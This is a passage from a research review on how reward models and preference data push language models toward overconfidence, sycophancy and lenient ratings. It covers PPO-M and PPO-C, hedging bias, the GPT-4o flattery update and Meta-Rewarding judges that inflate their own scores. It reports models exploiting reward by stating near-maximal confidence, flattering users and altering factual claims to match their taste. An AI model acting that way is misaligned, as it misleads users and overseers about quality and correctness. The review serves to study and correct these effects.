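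The main tests used ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and the DPO version of Tulu 2, which can serve as a reward model because a DPO model implies a reward for every response. Without numbers, both models usually gave the chosen response the higher reward. When the chosen response had a low number and the rejected response had a high one, they preferred the rejected response much more often. When the two responses were identical except for the number, they consistently preferred the one with the high number, even when both were copies of the rejected response.

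The wording was identical and the numbers were random, so only the number can explain the preference in the last two conditions. The other reward models Leng and colleagues tested also favoured high numbers, to varying degrees. The preference was weaker but still present without the instruction to state a confidence, so it depends partly on a prompt that gives the number a meaning.

The results count how often each response won. They don't measure how much reward an extra point of confidence earns, which the formulas in the previous section require to predict how far training will raise the number. The probe also doesn't compare a high number with no number, so it can't rule out that the reward models penalized low confidence more than they rewarded high confidence. If the model has to state a number, this distinction doesn't affect training, which depends only on differences in reward. If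 the number is optional, a model could avoid the penalty for low confidence by leaving it out.

### Two ways of changing the reward

Leng and colleagues then tried two methods of removing the preference. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It takes an existing reward model and trains it further on chosen and rejected responses, each with a high and a low number attached. Writing R for the reward, the loss for one pair of responses is

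loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response and low confidence on the rejected one. A reward model that gives high confidence one extra point on both responses has a loss of 1.63, compared with 1.39 for one that ignores the confidence numbers and 0.63 for one with a one-point preference in the right direction on both. The method doesn't need verified answers because it uses the existing preference labels as a proxy for correctness. This proxy can fail when both responses are right, so Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in quality where the datasets had scores to measure it.

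The other method, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model but prevents it from seeing the number. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r̂ for what remains, and then calculates the reward for training as

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose r̂ = 1, Δ = 2 and w = 2, so the response is worse than average. A confidence of 0.9 gives a final reward of 1 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.2, and a confidence of 0.1 gives 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−0.4) = 1.8. If r̂ were 3 instead, a confidence of 0.9 would give 3.8 and a confidence of 0.1 would give 2.2.

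PPO-C removes the general advantage of high numbers, but it doesn't reward accurate probabilities. The formula is linear in s, so the best confidence for a response is always 0 or 10, depending on whether its reward is below or above the average. A model that is right 70% of the time gets no extra reward for stating a 7. The running average also mixes rewards from different prompts, which are not directly comparable, so a good answer to a prompt whose responses all get low rewards could count as below average.

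### What happened in training

Leng and colleagues applied both methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, starting from SFT versions and using 20,480 prompts. For comparison, they ran ordinary PPO on the same prompts without the instruction to state a confidence. In another run, they added the instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the original reward model. PPO-M used the same prompts as this run, so the only intended difference is the reward model.

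The table gives averages over six sets of questions, which the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The fourth column is the highest average confidence consistent with the published figures. Calibration error is at least average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The true average is probably close to this limit, since the models were overconfident on most of the questions.

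| Training | Calibration error, Llama | Accuracy, Llama | Highest possible average confidence, Llama (out of 10) | Calibration error, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 51.5% | 9.41 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 54.1% | 9.52 | 0.40 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.46 | 53.8% | 9.97 | 0.41 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 54.4% | 9.19 | 0.33 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 53.6% | 8.69 | 0.35 |

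Ordinary PPO barely changed either model's calibration error. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than after SFT, but it reduced Llama's error on four of the six sets of questions and slightly raised Mistral's on five of the six.

Inflation was clearest when the training prompts asked for a confidence rating and the original reward model scored the responses. On the arithmetic problems, this version of Llama had an accuracy of 0.1046 and a calibration error of 0.8954, which add up to exactly 1. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. These figures imply that it rated practically every answer a 10.

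PPO-M differs from ordinary PPO in both its prompts and its reward model, so without this run it would be hard to tell whether practice at stating confidence had improved calibration by itself. In this run, practice with the original reward model made Llama's calibration worse. With the same prompts and the changed reward model, the error was lower on all six sets of questions for both Llama and Mistral. The way the reward model treats the number therefore affects the number that the trained model states.

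However, the changed reward model favours low confidence on rejected responses, so the two runs differ both because one preference was removed and because another was added. PPO-C with a small w comes closer to a neutral reward, because the reward model is not given the number and the adjustment is weak. With w = 0.5, Llama's average calibration error was 0.41 and its average confidence was at most 9.49, almost the same as after ordinary PPO. This suggests that the rise to nearly 10 came mostly from the reward model's response to the number, not from the confidence prompts themselves. The published tables give no margins of error, so small differences between runs may be due to chance.

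This is good evidence for the previous section's direct route, in which training prompts ask for a number and the reward favours high ones, but much weaker evidence for the indirect route. Ordinary PPO used the same reward model without adding a request for confidence to the prompts, and average confidence probably rose by only about a tenth of a point. The released PPO model in the first comparison seemed to change more, perhaps because its developers trained it longer or on different prompts.

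Adding the confidence prompts affected Mistral less than Llama. Mistral's training started with a KL penalty five times as strong as Llama's, which should reduce the shift according to the training formulas. It also used a different reward model and a lower learning rate, so the penalty may not be the reason for the smaller effect.

The changed reward lowered the models' stated confidence more reliably than it made that confidence informative about correctness. One measure of how informative it is, the AUC, is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Llama's average AUC was 0.55 after SFT, 0.51 after PPO with confidence prompts and the original reward model, and 0.56 after PPO-M. Mistral's fell from 0.55 after SFT to 0.52 after PPO-M, although its calibration error improved. The models' scores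 also remained concentrated on one number, which on one set of questions was 10 after ordinary PPO and 9 after PPO-M.

Leng and colleagues extended PPO-M to DPO by adding its two confidence terms to the DPO loss. They started from an existing DPO version of Mistral, whose average calibration error was 0.40, the same as after SFT. Further training with the confidence terms reduced the error to 0.26. Ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 0.32, so the confidence terms account for only about half of the improvement.

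### Words of certainty and doubt

Reward models also respond to confidence expressed in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on 183 questions about capital cities. The responses used 30 common phrasings, each classed as a plain statement, an expression of certainty or an expression of doubt. Plain statements such as "It's" received an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

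Plain statements scored 3.21 points higher than expressions of certainty, which corresponds to a preference of about 96% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model apparently favored simple wording and penalized doubt in particular. A preference for confidence alone would have ranked "I'm certain it's" above "It's". But plain wording also sounds confident to people. In a separate experiment, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the response expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

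Zhou and colleagues then examined the preference datasets behind the reward model. Words of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text 9% more often than text with words of certainty. They chose text with words of doubt 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with words of certainty.

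These human preferences are small compared with the reward gaps. If annotators choose plain text over doubtful text by a 9% margin, the corresponding reward gap is at most about 0.2 points, but the reward model's gap was 5.89. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak tendency. Part of the difference probably comes from the test itself, since most comparisons in the datasets involve longer responses that differ in many ways, while the test responses differed mainly in how certain they sounded. Zhou and colleagues also did not hold quality constant in the datasets, so annotators may have rejected some doubtful responses for their lower quality.

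In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the SFT model used more words of doubt than of certainty, while the model trained with RLHF used more words of certainty than of doubt. That fits a preference against doubt in the reward, but neither the annotators nor the reward model preferred words of certainty to plain statements. The prompts may explain why the RLHF model used words of certainty anyway, since many prompts explicitly asked for an expression of certainty or doubt, and the reward model did prefer certainty to doubt.

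### Newer reward models

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The closest replication on newer reward models is *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same OpenAssistant reward model and four recent ones. Three of the recent models, including one that led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI.

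The researchers took right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. They accepted that a reward model might prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one. But a hedged right answer should still score higher than a plain wrong one, and a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one.

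The reward models often failed both requirements. On average, they picked the right answer over an unhedged wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer included the hedge. On multiple-choice arithmetic, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the newer models nearly always preferred the one without a hedge. The main exception was the Allen Institute's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on one set of questions.

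| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Same loss after the correction (points) | Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

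The newer models lost more accuracy than the OpenAssistant model, in which Zhou and colleagues had already found a strong bias against expressions of doubt. The problem hasn't necessarily become worse, because the OpenAssistant model had less accuracy to lose. On one arithmetic test, it picked the right answer only about half the time even when the answers contained no hedges.

The correction in the table changes the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges, and treated the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each activation along this direction before the model computed its reward. The penalty for hedging almost disappeared, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, stayed at 70.1%. Much of the preference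 therefore seems to depend on a simple feature that can be removed without much damage elsewhere.

The last column of the table comes from a variation on Leng and colleagues' probe. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which version each reward model preferred. They avoided the scale from 0 to 10 because some reward models favoured particular numbers on such scales. In ratings, a reward that favours an 8 over both a 7 and a 9 would concentrate scores, and could raise or lower the average depending on where the ratings started.

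Four of the five reward models favoured higher confidence somewhat more often when the answer was right, so their preference for confidence is partly justified, although the correlations are low. Removing the directions linked to the confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model. For the two Llama-based models, full removal lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 and from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it also discarded useful information. A half-strength correction avoided that loss.

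Fein and colleagues showed that the preference persists in newer reward models, but they did not train language models against these rewards, so they did not measure how much it raises the trained models' confidence. Penalizing long responses could make the problem worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that models may respond to such a penalty by dropping their hedges to save words, and so become more confident. The study found lower accuracy and less informative confidence, but it used only one dataset, one reward model and one policy, and did not directly test whether the reward came to depend more on stated confidence.

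Recent language models' stated confidence is still unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could tell which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. The models also differed greatly in their average confidence, much as judges differ in their average ratings. The study cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who argue that SFT tends to keep confidence calibrated while PPO, GRPO and DPO inflate it by exploiting the reward. Leng and colleagues' results support only part of this account. Their SFT models were already badly overconfident on some tasks, and PPO clearly made Llama worse only when the training prompts asked it to state its confidence.

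### From confidence to ratings of other people's work

No one appears to have published the corresponding test for ratings, in which a reward model compares a high and a low rating of work by a third party, where the quality of the work is known. Someone may have run it as a small part of a study on another subject. Benchmarks for reward-model biases don't seem to include this test. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with seven categories of superficial quality, including assertiveness, sycophancy and sentiment, but none isolates the rating a response gives. The case that reward models favour high ratings therefore rests partly on an analogy with stated confidence.

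Stating confidence is closely analogous to giving a score. Leng and colleagues asked models how sure they were that a response was "accurate or helpful", which is almost asking them to rate their own work out of 10. In both cases the model writes a number on a fixed scale, and the reward model evaluates it as part of the response. The experiments show that training can push such a number to the top of its scale even when it is undeserved. If a reward model favoured high ratings of other people's essays, nothing in the training algorithm would prevent the same result.

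But one reason for a reward model to favour high confidence doesn't apply to high ratings. Stated confidence is evidence about the response's own accuracy. People who say they are unsure are more often wrong, so a reward model that can't check an answer may predict human choices better by giving lower scores to answers that state low confidence. A low rating is about the work being rated, so a response that gives an essay 3 out of 10 could still be an excellent assessment.

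A reward model that penalizes hedging could make ratings more decisive without making them higher. It would favour both "This essay deserves a 3" and "This essay deserves a 9" over "This might be around a 6", because the first two are equally certain and the third is less so. If it also treats middling scores as hedging, training could move weak essays down and strong ones up, increasing the slope without changing the offset. To produce leniency, the reward model would have to favour the 9 over the 3 even when the essay deserves a 3.

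The number can also depend on whose work it describes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that language models state higher confidence in their own answer than in an identical answer from a user, whether or not the answer is right. Part of the inflation in stated confidence is therefore specific to a model's own answers, so a model won't necessarily inflate its score for someone else's essay by the same amount. The study did not establish whether the effect also occurs in more subjective tasks, such as judging open-ended writing.

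Leng and colleagues note that existing datasets for training reward models generally lack prompts that ask for a confidence score. The preference for a confidence score of 9 over a 2 must therefore have come from something else in the data, plausibly the annotators' dislike of verbal doubt. This makes it more believable that a reward model could also learn to favour high ratings from examples that contain few ratings. That preference would need a different source, because a low mark for someone else's essay expresses criticism rather than doubt. The closest equivalent in the data would be a preference for praise over criticism.

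## Praise and agreement in human preference data

If people prefer praise to criticism, a model trained on their choices could learn that preference and give higher marks when it grades work. Most of the evidence comes from research on sycophancy in conversations with users, but a model acting as a judge often grades without a user present.

### Feedback that follows the user's taste

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to comment on mathematics solutions, 300 model-written arguments containing deliberate logical errors, and 400 short model-written poems. One version of the prompt gave no hint of the user's opinion. In the others, the user claimed that they liked the text, disliked it, had written it, or had not written it.

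GPT-4 then compared each comment with the one the same assistant had given without a hint, and picked the more positive. The "feedback positivity" of a prompt is the share of texts for which its comment won. Feedback sycophancy is the difference between two such shares:

feedback sycophancy = positivity when the user seems to favour the text − positivity when the user seems not to

The assistants gave warmer comments when the user liked or had written the text, and harsher ones when the user disliked it. These cues could even change an assistant's factual claims. For example, Claude 2 praised a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space when the user liked it. When the user disliked the same explanation, Claude 2 called its premise flawed and wrongly denied that sunlight contains a true mix of all visible wavelengths.

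This measure can't detect an assistant that is lenient to everyone, because it compares each assistant only with itself. Suppose that an essay deserves 6 out of 10, and that two imaginary assistants rate it as follows:

| What the user says | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like this essay" | 8 | 8 |
| Nothing | 6 | 8 |
| "I really dislike this essay" | 4 | 8 |

Assistant A is highly sycophantic but rates essays accurately when the user gives no opinion. Assistant B isn't sycophantic but always rates them two points too high. In a script that sends only the essay and a rubric, A would have an offset of 0 and B an offset of +2. Feedback sycophancy can also make a rating too low, as it does for A when the user dislikes the essay.

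### What annotators chose

To find out whether human choices encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted this model:

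P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum. Each weight α estimates how much annotators value a feature when the other features stay the same. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred. It remained so when the researchers left out parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

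No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Under the training formula given earlier, a reward gap of that size multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by about 1.3 when β is 1, and by about 2.6 when β is 0.25. A slight preference among annotators can therefore matter if the KL penalty is weak.

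The regression shows only a correlation, and "agreement" here includes some good behaviour. If a user asks for vegetarian recipes, a response that provides them agrees with the user's stated preference better than one that suggests beef. None of the 23 features measures whether a response praises the user's work or gives it a high mark. The closest is agreement with the user's implied preferences, since someone who shares a poem presumably hopes to hear that it is good.

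Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used Gemini 3 Flash to label users' claims in three preference datasets and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 responses, the model matched the majority label of three human raters 92% of the time. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response validates more | Both validate equally | Preferred response validates less | Wins for the more validating response, without ties |
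|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

In the first two datasets, when one response was more validating than the other, annotators preferred it almost 59% of the time. That is close to the 56% from the regression, although the 59% figure doesn't hold other features constant. The preference almost disappears in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

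The claims most relevant to score inflation are those users make about their own actions and output. When such a claim was valid, the share of preferred responses that validated more exceeded the share that validated less by 15.1 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. A reward model should learn that preference, because the user was right. When nobody could verify the claim, the margins were 8.6, 7.9 and −1.5 points, so annotators in two of the three datasets also leaned towards validation when it was less clearly deserved.

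Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. They add that if most claims in a dataset are valid, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons, and a model may still learn that agreement is generally rewarded. They did not test this by training models on the datasets. The datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and prompts, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

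People can only penalize undeserved agreement if they recognize it. In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and crowdworkers chose between a response that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers were not the users themselves and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time.

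The same reward model preferred agreement to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Much of that preference was probably due to the quality of the writing, since the researchers had chosen each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts using another reward model. The results for harder misconceptions are more informative. They fit the earlier prediction that inflation should be worst where annotators find quality hardest to judge, though agreeing with a false claim about physics isn't the same as overrating an essay.

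### The annotator's state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another way a preference for validation could enter the data. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. This preference would come from the annotator's condition and would not require the response to agree with the user's beliefs.

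If a share f of the comparisons comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating response by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47 in favor of the validating response, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Adding more annotators under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and testing the reward model against further choices by the same annotators would not reveal it.

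These values are illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements. It offers five predictions and a plan to compare three successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B on 200 prompts. That pilot would show whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable, but it could not show that the annotators' state had any effect. The hypothesis predicts that the effect will be strongest on prompts about distress or loneliness and nearly absent on neutral ones, so even if it is correct, it gives little reason to expect generous marks for a physics essay.

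### What happened when the reward changed

Annotators' choices affect a model only through the reward used to train it, so Sharma and colleagues also studied optimization directly. They generated 32 responses per prompt with a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of N. That reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant with a different reward model.

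"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measures feedback sycophancy, in which an assistant praises a text more when the user says they like it, and two other forms. The assistant may change its answer to match a user's guess. For Llama 2, a wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by up to 27%. The assistant may also repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author for a famous poem.

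| Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback follows the user's taste | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answers follow the user's guess | Fell | No reported rise | Rose |
| Assistant repeats the user's mistake | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy, the form most similar to an inflated rating, rose in all three cases. The other results are evidence against a general claim that optimizing for human preferences makes models more sycophantic. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed. Yang and colleagues' later results for open models also suggest this. Sharma and colleagues add that a reward that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it remained.

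They then changed the reward by inserting a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for accurate and objective feedback and the assistant agrees to give it. When the same reward model scored the same candidates with this exchange included, the responses it picked were less sycophantic.

Using two rewards to select from the same candidates for the same prompts gives stronger evidence than the regression, because only the reward can explain why the selections differ. The regression can't rule out that annotators chose an agreeing response for some quality that GPT-4's 23 features missed, in which case the agreement itself didn't affect their choice.

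Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, changed the reward in a different way. They trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They used about 400 labelled examples, including comments on poems that the user liked or disliked. The probe gives each response a sycophancy score S, and the new reward is

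R − λS

where R is the original reward. They set λ so that, among responses to the same poem, the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward did.

The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and each reward was used to select the highest-scoring comment. With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, selecting from more comments increased feedback sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the penalized reward.

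Another reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced feedback sycophancy without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. A penalty can therefore work even when the original reward wasn't encouraging sycophancy, so its success doesn't show that the reward was the cause. The evidence for a causal role is the rise in sycophancy under the unmodified UltraRM, though the Starling-RM result shows that not all reward models produce such a rise.

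Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may lack the bias because its preference data were entirely synthetic, or because it is too small to have learned it. It differs from UltraRM in both respects, so comparing the two can't show which explanation is right. In a test on 100 poems, the language model that Starling-RM's developers trained against it with reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model they started from. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning thus seemed to have opposite effects on sycophancy, as they did on repeated mistakes in the experiments with Claude, so best-of-N results are an imperfect guide to what training will do.

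The penalty may also have made the comments blander instead of fairer. In the probe's training examples about poems, the answers labelled sycophantic were positive or negative, depending on the user's taste, and the other answers were neutral. A reward that discourages all strong opinions would shrink the difference between comments to users who like a poem and comments to users who dislike it. Papadatos and Freedman report that difference but not whether the comments matched the quality of the poems. They did not train a model with the new reward, and they leave measuring any loss in general performance for later work.

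### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case in which a developer linked flattery to its own use of feedback. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

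OpenAI said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which probably amplified the shift. The new signal and the update's other changes, which concerned memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately.

Before the release, a small group of users tried the updated model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. People who use a flattering model briefly may therefore rate it well, which is the first step from human preferences to leniency.

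The episode provides less evidence about the later links. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither statement includes a comparison of the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes. Neither statement includes information on how the updated model scored essays or other work when no user had expressed an opinion.

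### When no user is in view

Among more recent models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% in a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. They sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, some of which concerned the user's own output. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

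The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about unrelated science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The increase therefore came from information about the user, not just from a longer prompt.

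An evaluation script usually contains no such information, but feedback sycophancy could still raise the model's scores if the model assumes that someone is hoping for good news. People who paste a poem into a chat and ask for comments have often written it themselves, so a model may have learned to treat unlabelled work as the user's own. It would then be too kind even without a cue, and its sycophancy towards an imagined author would look like uniform leniency.

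One result from Papadatos and Freedman is consistent with this idea. The language model trained against Starling-RM gave a warmer comment than it did without a cue for 70% of poems when the user said they liked the poem, but for only 7% when the user said they disliked it. If the cues made no difference, both figures would be around 50%. Dislike shifted the figure about twice as far as liking did, as one would expect if the comments without a cue were already warm and left little room for more praise. But "I really dislike the poem" may simply be a stronger cue. The comparison also doesn't show whether the comments without a cue were warmer than the poems deserved.

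None of the sycophancy studies in this section measures both feedback sycophancy and uniform leniency in the same model. Sharma and colleagues specified how logically sound each argument should be, on a scale from 1 to 9, when they generated the arguments. They could therefore have checked whether the uncued comments were too favorable to weak arguments, but they compared the comments only with one another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked responses against labels for whether each claim was valid, but every message came from a user with a stake in the answer.

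The terminology makes it easy to mistake evidence of one tendency for evidence of the other. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" for results that don't measure human perception. Jain and colleagues used that term for their lenient judges of programming feedback, although no user in that experiment had said which verdict they wanted.

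## Judges trained on preferences between judgments

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University trained a model on the scores it gives, which none of the sycophancy studies did, and the scores rose. This is the most direct observation so far of a preference for high scores leading to higher ratings, although the preference came from a language model, not people.

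### One model in three roles

The method extends self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. In that approach, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and learns by DPO to favour the high-scoring ones. Meta-Rewarding also trains the model as a judge. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on examples of judging, built from responses that people had ranked. They then ran four rounds of training with 5,000 prompts each. A full round has five steps:

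1. The model writes seven responses to each prompt.
2. It judges each response 11 times. A judgment consists of a short justification and a score out of 5, and the response's final score is the average.
3. For each prompt, a high-scoring and a low-scoring response form a training pair.
4. The model then acts as a "meta-judge". It takes the response whose scores varied most, compares the judgments of that response two at a time, and picks the more accurate one. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these verdicts into a rating for each judgment, and the judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a second training pair.
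5. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Suppose the judgments of one response include scores of 3, 4 and 5. If the meta-judge tends to prefer higher scores, a judgment with a 5 will often be labelled as preferred and one with a 3 as rejected. DPO then makes the model more likely to write judgments that end in a 5. Pairing the most preferred judgment with the least preferred can also turn a mild tendency in single comparisons into a stronger one in the training pairs.

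### The rise in scores

When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score in 63.04% of decided comparisons in the first round and 97.68% in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares correspond to reward gaps of about 0.5 and 3.7. Each round's comparisons come from the model as it was at the start of that round, so the 63% describes the model before any training on its own judgments.

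Preferring the higher score can be correct, for instance when the judge has overlooked the merits of a good response. But the meta-judge preferred the higher score 97.68% of the time. For those choices to be right, the stricter judgment would have to be better in only about one in 43 comparisons, which is hard to believe. The meta-judge had also become less sensitive to the judgments' content. When the scores were equal, it picked the first judgment 88% of the time, up from 48%.

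The judge and the meta-judge are the same model, which may explain why the preference grew so quickly. A model that has learned to give higher scores will probably pick the higher score as the more accurate one when it compares two judgments. Ordinary RLHF usually lacks this feedback loop, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Each version of the judge scored responses from the original Llama model, so the rise must come from the judge. The model's own responses improved over the four rounds, with its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo going from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. If each version had scored its own latest responses, this improvement could have explained the higher scores.

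Without human scores on the same scale, we can't tell from the rise whether the judge ended up too generous, since 4.1 may have been too low. DPO also trained the model on response pairs and judgment pairs together, so the response pairs may have contributed to the rise. The researchers also trained a baseline on response pairs alone, which could have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report the baseline's average score.

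### Ranking and leniency

The researchers also tested how well the judge ranked responses in three sets. The first had 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders, the second had pairs of the judge's own highest- and lowest-scored responses, and the third had responses that people had ranked. The table gives the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the first two sets and with people on the third, counting ties as half.

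| Judge | Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | Pairs chosen by the judge | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 51.5% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 56.5% | 60.1% | 57.7% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 55.1% | 61.6% | 66.6% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 57.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| Response pairs only, round 2 | 52.7% | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| Response pairs only, round 4 | 53.0% | 64.4% | 61.5% |

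After two rounds, agreement was higher on two of the three tests and unchanged on the third, even though scores had risen by 0.6 points. The improvements are small, and with 170 pairs, a gain of 3.6 points could easily be chance. The gain on human rankings had disappeared by round 4. On the pairs the judge chose itself, training on response pairs alone did equally well by the end. Still, the judge became clearly more lenient without becoming worse at ranking, so leniency and ranking accuracy can change separately.

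Part of the reason may be that the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric called for whole points. A judge that once gave two responses a 3 and a 4 can now give them 4.5 and 4.75 and still rank them correctly.

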